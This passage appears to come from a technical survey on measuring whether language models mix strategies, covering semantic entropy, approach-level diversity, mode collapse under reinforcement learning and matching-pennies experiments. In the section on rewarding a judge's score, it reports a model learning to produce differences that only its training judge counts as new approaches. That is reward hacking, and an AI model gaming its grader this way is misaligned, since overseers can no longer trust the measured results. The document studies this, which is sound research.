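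Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, take a Bayesian approach that gets more out of each sample. They start with a belief about the probabilities of the meanings, update it with the counts, and average the entropy over everything the belief still allows. In the basic version, with $K$ possible meanings and a starting weight $\alpha$ on each, the expected entropy is

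$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(A+1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{a_j}{A}\,\psi(a_j+1), \qquad a_j = \alpha + n_j, \quad A = \sum_j a_j,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. With $K=3$ and $\alpha=1$, the Canberra sample gives 0.85 nats instead of 0.80.

The difference is larger when all the samples agree. Ten identical answers have a count-based entropy of 0, but the Bayesian estimate with the same settings is 0.47 nats, because ten samples can easily miss a less common answer. If a debater uses a second argument 10% of the time, 35% of ten-speech samples will contain only its main argument, so a count-based entropy of 0 is weak evidence of a pure strategy.

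The full method also sets each meaning's probability to at least the total probability of its sampled texts, treats the number of meanings as unknown, and keeps sampling until the estimate is precise enough. It predicted errors as well as the original method did, using 59% as many samples.

### Where semantic entropy fails

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines questions where all the sampled answers agree. Semantic entropy is 0 for all of these questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. In some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Using the model's raw pre-softmax scores instead of semantic entropy raised the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.67.

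A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of 0. This is a serious failure if semantic entropy is used to detect errors, but 0 is the correct value for a measure of mixing, because the model is playing a pure strategy. Low semantic entropy shows that a model is consistent, and a deceptive model can also be consistent.

Another failure matters more for debate because it comes from the structure of long texts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared false claims that began a run of false claims with those that directly followed another. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on the follow-on claims, which were almost four times as common. The model writes each follow-on claim with the earlier false claim in its context, and this lowers its uncertainty.

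A speech can behave in the same way. If a debater picks its argument at random in the first sentence, the rest of the speech follows from that choice, so resampling only the rest will show almost no variation in the argument. To measure how random the choice is, one has to sample whole speeches from the start of the turn.

### Why entailment doesn't work for arguments

Grouping proofs of the same theorem by conclusion puts every correct proof in one group, so the entropy is 0 even if the model uses five different methods. Comparing the full texts can instead separate proofs that use the same method. One proof by induction may include an intermediate result that another leaves out, so the second doesn't entail the first. If none of ten long proofs entails another, each forms its own group, and the entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats even if all ten use the same method. Using strict logical entailment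 doesn't help either, because all theorems follow from the axioms and so entail each other.

Farquhar and colleagues ran into the length problem with biographies written by GPT-4. When they resampled a sentence, it might be about the person's family one time and their profession the next. The order of the facts varied between samples, which didn't indicate whether the facts were correct. So they split each biography into separate claims, had a model write six questions that might be answered by each claim, and sampled three new answers to each question. The entropy of these answers predicted which claims were false better than asking GPT-4 directly.

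For a debater, however, the strategy is often the choice of which facts to bring up. Splitting a speech into claims and measuring the uncertainty about each one leaves out that choice. If a debater knew ten facts with certainty and picked three at random for every speech, this method would give an entropy near 0.

The biography test also used a looser rule, which treats two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would fix the BSkyB error, but the groups can then depend on the order of the samples. For example, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998", which contradict each other. All three form one group if "1998" comes first, but the two full dates are put in separate groups if one of them comes first. The split of total entropy into strategy entropy and wording entropy assumes that a text determines its label, which is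 false when the label also depends on sample order.

Length also distorts the probability-weighted estimate. Debater C from the first section mixes evenly over three arguments, but its choices between synonyms typically make two of its speeches differ in probability by a factor of tens of thousands. In a sample of ten, the most probable speech therefore gets nearly all the weight, and the estimated strategy entropy is close to 0 instead of 1.10 nats. Farquhar and colleagues compare texts by their average log-probability per token, which makes the weights of C's speeches almost equal. This brings the result close to the count-based estimate, which is simpler and better for speeches.

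### Grouping solutions by approach

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, group solutions to mathematics problems by method. They define approach-level diversity as variation in the strategies used across correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
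- the way the problem is set up, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry or classical geometry without coordinates

One problem in the paper gives a triangle with sides $AB = 9$, $BC = 12$ and $AC = 15$, and asks for the length of the angle bisector from $C$, which meets $AB$ at $D$. The paper prints six correct solutions by one model, all of which start by using the angle bisector theorem to get $AD = 5$ and $DB = 4$. Four then use a formula for the length of a bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. All arrive at $4\sqrt{10}$, so the entropy is 0 when the solutions are grouped by answer, but it is 0.87 nats when they are grouped by the tool used in the final step, which splits them 4/1/1.

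To test whether people can apply the definition consistently, Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. For each problem, they chose two pairs that they thought shared an approach and two that they thought didn't. Two annotators, from a group of 17 with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, then labelled each pair. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random labelling. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

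The researchers settled the annotators' disagreements themselves and compared the final labels with those of a language-model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The judge matched 85% of the labels overall, including 62 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed, but only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also matched 85% overall, but matched fewer of the pairs on which the annotators had agreed. A language model can therefore sort the easy cases about as well as people do, but the labels for hard cases depend on who is judging.

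The judge receives up to eight solutions at a time and sorts them into groups. It then merges groups across batches by comparing one representative from each. Early prompts produced too many groups because the judge separated solutions that differed only in notation or in how they checked the answer. The final prompt includes an instruction to merge solutions when in doubt, particularly when one sentence could explain why both work.

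The groups also seem to matter in practice. Lee and colleagues gave small models outlines of different approaches to the same problem and took a majority vote over 16 solutions. Spreading the 16 solutions over four approaches instead of one raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 58.1% to 64.9%, and that of Llama-3.2-3B from 45.0% to 57.4%. The average quality of a single solution was the same by design, so the gain suggests that solutions with the same approach tend to share errors.

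### Why word overlap and embeddings fall short

Most earlier measures of diversity compare texts directly. Lee and colleagues tested two common ones on the labelled pairs: overlap in two-word sequences, and distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Both sometimes scored two versions of the same approach as more different than two different approaches.

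Paraphrasing caused part of the problem. The researchers rewrote solutions without changing the approach, for example by turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. Even small changes like this put solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches. Also changing the whole presentation made little further difference.

The other cause was that correct solutions to a problem share material. They usually restate the same conditions, take the same first steps and format the answer in the same way. Correct solutions to the typical problem had a word overlap of 61%, and both measures did worse on problems with more overlap. For example, the triangle solutions have nearly identical openings but different final steps.

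A larger test covered five measures, including one that uses a language model to break solutions into steps. Each measure was used to identify the more varied of two sets of four solutions. The measures did well when one set used one approach and the other used two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. This would be a problem in any game that calls for mixing three or more strategies.

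### Training for variety

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems tends to reduce the number of methods a model uses, and some training methods reward diversity to prevent this. Lee and colleagues tested whether they succeed. Their measure was approach coverage, the average number of different approaches in 16 correct solutions. If the judge has sorted $M$ correct solutions into groups of sizes $n_i$, the expected coverage of $N$ of them is

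$$\sum_i \left(1 - \binom{M-n_i}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}\right).$$

Each term is the chance that at least one solution from group $i$ is among the $N$.

They trained two models for 100 steps, once with a reward for correct answers only and once with each of three added diversity rewards. One of these rewards distance between embeddings. The other two come from a method named DIVER and reward differences in wording or in equations. The results were:

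| Reward | Coverage, 3B model | Coverage, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Plus embedding distance | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Plus different wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Plus different equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than it had before training. With the 7B model, all three diversity rewards did worse than rewarding correctness alone. Repeating the 3B runs with three random seeds showed no clear difference between the diversity rewards and the correctness reward, but the trained models again used far fewer approaches than the starting model.

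DIVER did keep up the scores it was rewarding. To find out how, the researchers split its wording score, the average difference in wording over all pairs of solutions, into two parts:

$$\text{wording diversity} = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{same}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{different}} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of pairs that use the same approach, and the two $\mu$ terms are the average differences within and across approaches. The score rose between steps 25 and 100, and 80.6% of the gain came from an increase in $\mu_{\text{same}}$. The model mostly learned to write up the same approach in more ways, as Debater A does with its single argument.

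Coverage measures mixing only indirectly, because it counts rare approaches almost as much as common ones. With 16 solutions, a model that splits its solutions evenly between two approaches has a coverage of 2.00, and one that splits them 90/10 has a coverage of 1.81. Their strategy entropies are 0.69 and 0.33 nats. An opponent who prepares for the more common approach will be right 50% of the time against the first model and 90% of the time against the second. Computing exploitability requires the group sizes, which the judge's sorting already provides.

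### Rewarding the judge's score

Lee and colleagues trained the 3B model with a direct reward for the number of approaches. During training, an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and each solution in a group of size $n$ earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eight correct solutions with the same approach earn a total bonus of 2.83, while eight split evenly between two approaches earn 4. They also tried a smoothed version of this bonus and a steeper one of $1/n$. They measured the results with GPT-5.2, which was not used in training.

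| Reward | Coverage by GPT-5.2 (held out) | Coverage by Qwen (used in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Plus $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Plus smoothed $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Plus $1/n$ | 1.49 | 1.71 |

With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus, coverage fell by 38% according to the held-out judge, GPT-5.2, but by only 18% according to the training judge, Qwen. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen before training, but fewer within the first few steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce differences that only the training judge counts as new approaches.

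The reversal supports that explanation, because it appeared with all three bonuses and not with the correctness reward alone. But the training judge's figures were barely better than in the correctness-only run, so the model didn't exploit the judge very successfully. The experiment tested only one model size. The human labels are for solutions by models without this training, so the 85% agreement may not hold for solutions that a model has learned to make look different.

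### What a rule for debate arguments would need

Lee and colleagues sort solutions by how a mathematician would describe them. Sorting debate speeches by which replies defeat them can produce different groups. Two of the four triangle solutions that use the length formula wrongly state that the right angle is at $A$ instead of $B$. Nothing else depends on this error, so all four belong together under the approach definition. In a debate, an opponent could point out the error and make the judge doubt the rest, so the two solutions that contain it may need a separate group. If instead the only step open to attack is the angle bisector theorem at the start, all six solutions are the same strategy, whatever they do afterwards.

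A rule for speeches therefore has to cover the premises a speech relies on, the evidence it gives for them, the points it concedes or leaves undefended, and the speaker's choice of facts.

One could build such groups from a fixed set of replies by having a judge score every reply against every speech. Suppose the speaker's chances of winning are:

| Speech | Reply attacks the premise | Reply attacks the source |
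|---|---|---|
| Blunt version | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Same argument, reworded | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Same argument, hedged | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Different premise, weaker source | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The first two speeches form one group, and each of the others forms its own group. Grouping by topic would probably have put the hedged version with the first two.

If the scores are exact, this method never separates speeches that use the same strategy, but it may merge different strategies that would score differently only against a reply nobody tried. Since merging groups never raises the entropy, the result is a lower bound on the true strategy entropy. Real scores contain noise, so the rule also needs a tolerance, which brings back the ordering problem from the biography test. A speech that scores 0.5 may be within the tolerance of speeches that score 0.4 and 0.6, even when those two are not within the tolerance of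 each other.

Grading errors can also add a lot of false strategy entropy. If a debater always makes the same argument, but the grader mistakenly puts 15% of its speeches in a second group, the measured strategy entropy is 0.42 nats unless the analyst corrects for the error rate. To estimate that rate, people would have to label speeches by the trained debater. The grader should have played no part in the debater's training.

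## Arithmetic puzzles and the point where a strategy is chosen

Grading errors disappear in tasks where a program can list every valid solution and label each one exactly. The number puzzle Countdown is such a task, and Zhou and Li (2026) used it in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* to find where in a solution a trained model loses its variety.

### Listing every solution

In a Countdown puzzle, the player combines three or four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to reach a target, using each number exactly once. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 or 7 × (9 − 5) − 4. Zhou and Li's solver lists all valid expressions and treats reorderings such as 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 as the same solution. A second program that shares no code with the solver produced identical lists for 500 puzzles.

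They group the solutions into families by the first number and the first operation. The first two solutions above belong to the "4 ×" family and the third to the "7 ×" family. Their 150 test puzzles average 2.53 families each. The family is the strategy label, and a program reads it off the final answer, so nobody has to interpret the text. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appear at least once in 320 samples, averaged over puzzles.

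### Accuracy rose and coverage fell

Zhou and Li followed two 3-billion-parameter models through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They trained one themselves with PPO, in which a second network predicts an answer's score and the model learns from the difference between the predicted and actual scores. The other came from a public run with GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same puzzle.

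| Run and training step | Accuracy on a single try | Solved within 256 tries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

In the PPO run, single-try accuracy rose more than fivefold while coverage fell by two thirds. (The paper's text calls the gain fiftyfold, which fits step 25, not step 50.)

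The model solved 91 puzzles at least once at step 50, but at step 275 it never solved 33 of them. These 33 puzzles account for slightly more than half of the fall in coverage. That part of the fall may have little to do with strategy, because the later model gave no readable answer to any of them. On the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps, coverage still fell from 0.564 to 0.286, so the model did lose variety on puzzles it could solve.

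In the GRPO run, the entropy over opening families fell from 1.585 to 0.760 nats. With so few families per puzzle, the average entropy within a puzzle can't be much above 1 nat, so the published figure probably uses finer labels, such as counting 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 as different openings. Part of the fall may therefore be a change in wording. For the PPO run, Zhou and Li compared the entropy over families puzzle by puzzle, which is closer to strategy entropy. It fell by an average of 0.144 nats, and the share of the most common family rose by 7 percentage points. Both changes are much smaller than the fall in coverage suggests, because coverage counts rare solutions as much as common ones.

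### Entering a family and completing it

A model can fail to use a family because it never starts down that path or because it starts and then gets the arithmetic wrong. For a family $b$ of puzzle $x$, the two factors multiply:

$$P(\text{solve via } b\mid x) = P(\text{enter } b\mid x)\cdot P(\text{complete}\mid x, b).$$

To see which factor training had changed, Zhou and Li took valid solutions generated by the solver and computed the log-probability each model assigned to each token. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token for tokens before the first operation and by 0.28 nats per token for later ones, a ratio of 16. In the GRPO run, the figures were 8.08 and 0.71 nats, a ratio of 11.

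Per-token averages exaggerate the contrast because the opening is so short. In total, the PPO model's shift was 8.5 nats before the first operation and 3.1 nats after it. Some of the shift before the operation may also reflect phrasing. The largest increase came three tokens before the operation, where the solver's token had a negative log-probability of 8.6 nats even at step 25. An even choice among four numbers would give each a negative log-probability of 1.4 nats, so the model probably assigned little probability to any number at that position.

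A second experiment is more convincing. Zhou and Li gave the model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let it continue. At step 275, the model completed a solution in the chosen family 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to find the opening itself. Part of this rise is automatic, because supplying the opening sets the first factor to 1. But only 7.0% of the possible calculations from these openings reach the target, so the model did better than chance. At step 50 the rate was 11.3%, so the model got better at carrying out these solutions while it was choosing among them less evenly.

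The same holds for families that the model had stopped using. At step 50 it had used 28 families that never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. When given the opening of one of these, the later model completed it 52.9% of the time, about as often as before. The rate was 8.7% for a broader set of 276 families that the later model never entered. A model that once used a strategy may still be able to complete it if the context prompts the first step, even when the strategy is missing from hundreds of samples.

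Raising the temperature didn't bring the lost solutions back. Across 20 combinations of sampling settings, the best coverage at step 275 was 0.194, compared with 0.337 at step 50. The best combination used a temperature of 2 and a cutoff that removed very unlikely tokens. Without the cutoff, accuracy at that temperature fell to 0.9%. Asking the model for a different method raised coverage by only 0.014.

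### Larger models and longer solutions

Countdown is one small task, both models had 3 billion parameters, and Zhou and Li trained only one PPO run. After the opening, a solution needs just 6 to 10 more tokens, so there is little left to get wrong. In ordinary mathematics problems hundreds of tokens follow, and nobody can list all the solutions. For these, Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation in a text as a substitute for the opening, and averaged the results over six benchmarks:

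| Model | Accuracy on a single try | Entropy of first calculation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before reinforcement learning | 0.379 | 1.063 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 0.510 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, before | 0.377 | 1.207 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, after | 0.546 | 0.711 |
| OLMo-3 7B, before | 0.508 | 1.269 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after | 0.613 | 1.137 |

The narrowing recurred in both Qwen models. In one word problem, a man drops some cookies and has 110 left, and the question is how many he baked last year. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. Afterwards it did so in none of 64 samples and nearly always set up an equation. OLMo-3, which had gone through two other stages of training before reinforcement learning, lost much less variety, so the narrowing isn't inevitable. The first calculation is only a rough label for the method, because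 two solutions can start with different calculations and still use the same method.

### Other tasks with exact labels

*DyJR* includes an experiment in which the researchers built the strategies in beforehand. They taught a model five ways of turning a question into a database query, such as dividing the question into parts or planning the query first. Each of these protocols starts with its own fixed phrase, so a program can identify it. They then drew 32 responses to each test question and counted the protocols:

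| Model | Protocols seen in 32 responses |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | all five on about 80% of questions |
| After GRPO | only one on 95% of questions |
| After the paper's own method | at least two on 89% of questions |

The count is made within each question, so it is direct evidence about mixing, but a model that uses other protocols 5% of the time would still produce 32 identical labels about one time in five. The labels also depend on phrases, and a model could open with "Query Plan" and then reason in some other way. Two of the five protocols only imitate how DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o write.

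d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of five kinds of task, including Countdown and graph coloring, in which a program both checks an answer and identifies which solution it is. They measured variety as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each task with three reinforcement-learning objectives, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 cases.

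They also sampled seven leading models without training them. All had fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem, on a scale where two equally common solutions count as 2. On 128 of the graph-coloring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was right every time, but 95.1% of its pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. An opponent who always guessed its most common coloring for each problem would be right at least 95.1% of the time. The prompts gave the models no reason to vary their answers, so this result describes their default behavior and doesn't show that they can't randomize.

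### Uncertain tokens and strategic choices

The Countdown results fit the finding that a minority of uncertain tokens, the forking tokens described in the first section, steer a model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues also tested how much these tokens matter in training by updating the model only at the most uncertain fifth of tokens. Compared with training on all tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 edition of a US mathematics competition. Training only on the other four fifths gave much worse results.

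This is strong evidence that learning depends on the uncertain tokens, but not every uncertain token is a choice of strategy. If a model is equally likely to write "thus" or "so" and continues the same way after either, the token has 0.69 nats of entropy and no effect on the strategy. The same is true if a Countdown model is equally likely to start with 4 × 7 or 7 × 4.

The part of a token's entropy that concerns strategy is the expected drop in uncertainty about the strategy label $S$ once the token $Y_t$ is known:

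$$I_t = H(S\mid x, Y_{<t}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(S\mid x, Y_{\le t})\big].$$

Here $Y_{<t}$ is the text before the token, $Y_{\le t}$ includes it, and the average runs over the possible tokens. $I_t$ lies between zero and the token's entropy $H_t$. Uncertainty about the label starts at $H(S\mid x)$ and ends at zero when the text is complete, so the expected sum of the $I_t$ equals the strategy entropy. To estimate $I_t$, one can fix each likely token in turn, sample many continuations and compare how often each strategy follows.

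The token where a model chooses its strategy can also have too little entropy to count as a forking token. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.672 nats, which a choice between two tokens reaches only if the odds are 60/40 or closer to even. If a model picks between two strategies at a single token with 80/20 odds, that token's entropy is below the threshold.

The choice of strategy can also come later in a response. In the GRPO run on Countdown, the entropy of the first operation the model tried in its reasoning fell from 2.225 to 0.081 nats, while the entropy of the openings of its final answers was still 0.760 nats. By the end of training, the model nearly always began its search in the same way, so most of the remaining variety must have come from later steps.

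### Why a correctness reward doesn't preserve a mix

All these training runs gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that any distribution over correct solutions maximizes this reward. A model that always gives the same correct solution scores 1 on average, and so does a model that chooses evenly among ten correct solutions.

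Indifference alone doesn't explain why models narrow, but the path that training takes does. Suppose a model chooses among a few complete solutions by a softmax over scores $z_y$, and let $Z$ be the total probability of the correct ones. The gradient of $Z$ with respect to the score of a correct solution is

$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial z_y} = \pi_y\,(1-Z),$$

where $\pi_y$ is that solution's probability. A small training step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the log-odds between two correct solutions by $\eta(1-Z)(\pi_1-\pi_2)$. The more common solution gains on the other as long as the model still makes mistakes. Suppose two correct solutions start at 30% and 10%, with one wrong answer at 60%. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the odds between the two correct solutions have gone from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1, although the reward never favored either.

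Lochab and colleagues derive the same kind of drift for GRPO and add the effect of sampling. Even if all correct solutions start equally likely, a finite batch contains more of some than of others, and in their small simulation the model converged on whichever solution gained a lead. A solution that becomes rare then rarely appears in training. At 1% probability, it appears in only about 8% of batches of eight samples.

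In a game, the reward depends on the opponent, so an adaptive opponent can penalize a player for becoming predictable. But at equilibrium, every strategy in the player's mix again earns the same reward against the opponent's strategy. In the three-step proof game, the prover earned 0.8 wherever it put the flaw. If the opponent is fixed at its equilibrium strategy, training no longer corrects changes in the prover's probabilities, and they can start to drift toward its most common choice.

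### What an entropy bonus rewards

The usual remedy is to add a bonus for entropy. If the bonus applies to the entropy of the whole text, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \beta H(\pi),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for text $y$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to the same constant, because the probabilities must add up to 1, gives $r(y) - \beta\ln\pi(y) = \text{const}$, and so $\pi(y)\propto e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Now suppose that the reward depends only on the strategy, and that strategy $s$ has $N_s$ possible wordings and reward $r_s$. Adding up the probabilities of its wordings gives

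$$p(s) \propto N_s\, e^{r_s/\beta}.$$

With equal rewards, the model uses each strategy in proportion to its number of wordings. Suppose one strategy's text has 20 places where either of two synonyms would work, and another's has 10. They have $2^{20}$ and $2^{10}$ wordings, so the model uses the first 1,024 times as often. Its strategy entropy is then only 0.008 nats, although the entropy of the whole text is the highest possible for those rewards.

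The bonus in effect adds $\beta\ln N_s$ to each strategy's reward for its wordings. The two arguments would be equally likely only if the one with fewer wordings had a reward $\beta\ln 1024 = 6.9\beta$ higher. In a game, the opponent's replies would reduce the reward of the overused argument and limit the imbalance, but the bonus would still shift the mix away from equilibrium. A bonus on strategy entropy alone would remove the factor $N_s$ but still push toward uniform mixing.

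Lochab and colleagues use this objective to argue that the best policy is uniform over correct outputs. Such a policy isn't uniform over strategies, for the reason just given. They also state that a small enough bonus gives wrong outputs zero probability, but by the formula each wrong output still has $e^{-1/\beta}$ times the probability of a correct one.

Training software usually rewards average token entropy instead of the entropy of the whole text, so the formula is only a guide, but the available evidence agrees with it. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of equations in a correct solution that don't appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. This share averaged 0.182 after plain GRPO and 0.154 with an entropy bonus.

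Another common addition is a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The same derivation then gives $p(s)\propto p_0(s)\,e^{r_s/\beta}$, where $p_0(s)$ is how often the starting model used the strategy. With equal rewards, this preserves the original mix of strategies, however many wordings each has. Neither Zhou and Li's PPO run nor the GRPO baseline in *DyJR* used this penalty. d'Aliberti and colleagues tried it at several strengths and compared it with their own method, which stores one example of each solution found and trains on all of them equally. For the same amount of variety, the penalty gave lower accuracy on average, although it did better on two of the three tasks where they could compare the two.

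## Matching pennies played by language models

The puzzles in the previous section had no opponent, so a model lost nothing by giving the same solution every time. In matching pennies, an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a lopsided version of the game to separate two skills that mixing requires: selecting the right probabilities and then making choices that follow them.

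### The game and its equilibrium

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had already tried the game on people. Row picks Top or Bottom while Column picks Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's, in multiples of a base prize $u$:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $k$, 1 | 1, 2 |
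| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set the multiplier $k$ to 2, 4 or 8. Let $p$ be the probability that Row plays Top and $q$ the probability that Column plays Left. Column is willing to mix only if Left and Right earn it the same on average, and Row only if Top and Bottom do:

$$p + 2(1-p) = 2p + (1-p) \;\Rightarrow\; p = \tfrac12, \qquad kq + (1-q) = q + 2(1-q) \;\Rightarrow\; q = \tfrac1k .$$

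Each player's equilibrium probabilities therefore depend on the other player's prizes. Raising $k$ makes Top more attractive to Row, but Row should still play it half the time, while Column should play Left less often. People tend to get this wrong. Foster reports that 96% of Goeree and Holt's Row players chose Top in the version corresponding to $k=8$.

### Six models and twelve prompts

Foster tested three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The downloadable models answered both with and without written reasoning, and the commercial ones only with reasoning. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant" and listed what both players would earn. It didn't give the equilibrium or tell the model to randomize.

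Language models often favor a particular letter or whichever option comes first. To separate these biases from strategy, Foster wrote each prompt in 12 versions, using three pairs of letters as names for the actions, both ways of assigning the letters in a pair, and both listing orders. Every reply came from a new conversation. Across the 12 versions and three base prizes, Foster collected 1,440 replies from each downloadable model and 360 from each commercial model for each role and value of $k$.

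A second task had no opponent. The prompt specified the probability with which the model should choose one letter rather than the other, for nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. Because the model did not have to work out the probability itself, any error was in carrying out the instruction.

### Computing the mix, then picking one action

With reasoning, all six models favored the action that offered them the larger prize, much as people do. Playing as Row with $k=8$, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies.

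Foster read 68 randomly selected replies from the games with $k=4$ and $k=8$, including 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku. In 45 of those 48, the model calculated its equilibrium probabilities correctly, and in all 48 it then argued for a single action. In some replies as Column, the model chose Right because it has the higher equilibrium probability, even though that probability is only 75% or 87.5%. In others, it concluded that both actions would earn the same and chose Left because that might raise the two players' joint earnings. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

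A fixed choice can be a good one in a single game against a stranger. If the opponent chooses Top 96% of the time, as Goeree and Holt's subjects did, Column earns an average of $1.96u$ from Right and $1.04u$ from Left. In all ten of the Column replies that Foster read, Gemini predicted that the large prize would attract Row, and chose Right. But in eight of the ten Row replies, it chose Top on the assumption that Column would play Left fairly often, although it never played Left as Column when $k$ was 4 or 8.

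Differences in reasoning between replies can also produce a mix that no single reply aimed for. As Column at $k=8$, Gemma 4 chose Left in 14.7% of replies and Haiku in 16.7%, close to the equilibrium share of 12.5%. Their choices varied between replies to the same prompt, so an opponent would have had trouble predicting them. But at $k=4$, where the equilibrium share is 25%, they chose Left in only 16.2% and 19.4% of replies. The models' probabilities of choosing Left barely changed with $k$ and happened to be close to equilibrium at $k=8$.

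### Half and half without mixing

At $k=2$, both players should choose each action half the time. As Row, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies. It chose Top exactly half the time, as perfect play would, only because six of Foster's 12 prompt versions listed Top first and six listed it second.

Gemma 4's strategy entropy was 0 for any one prompt, although the entropy of its pooled choices was 0.69 nats. An opponent who knew the listing order could earn $2u$ every time instead of the equilibrium average of $1.5u$. The other models did nearly the same. Qwen3.8 chose the first-listed action in 1,432 replies, Nemotron in 1,438, and each commercial model in 348 to 355 of 360 replies. These results are real examples of the population Osborne describes, in which half the people always show heads and half always show tails.

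Comparing replies to the same prompt shows whether a model is actually randomizing. If a model chooses one of two actions with probability $p$, two independent replies agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 50% when $p=1/2$. At $k=2$, Gemma 4's replies as Row agreed 100% of the time. Gemini's replies as Column agreed 50% of the time, so it did mix evenly in that role.

Pooling over time can mislead in the same way. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had pairs of identical models play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters alternated between heads and tails, so their overall shares of each matched the equilibrium. When the models always took the most probable token, the two copies alternated in step. With two of the models, the player who wins on a match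 won all 50 rounds, and with the third it won 46. The measured distance from equilibrium was still zero for all three, because it depends only on the overall shares.

Foster found a similar pattern after showing models their previous choices in the stated-probability task. When the target was 50%, five of the six models came within 5 points of it, but they did so by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, so anyone who saw the last choice could usually guess the next. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences.

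### Carrying out a stated probability

Without the record of past choices, the reasoning models almost always gave the more likely letter. Four of the six did so in every reply where the stated probabilities were unequal. Their average error over the nine probabilities was between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. A model that always gave the more likely letter, and chose evenly between the two when they were equally likely, would have an average error of 15.4 points.

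The same failure occurs with prompts other than Foster's. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with probability 49% and got "0" nearly every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, though it gave the right percentages when asked to describe the distribution.

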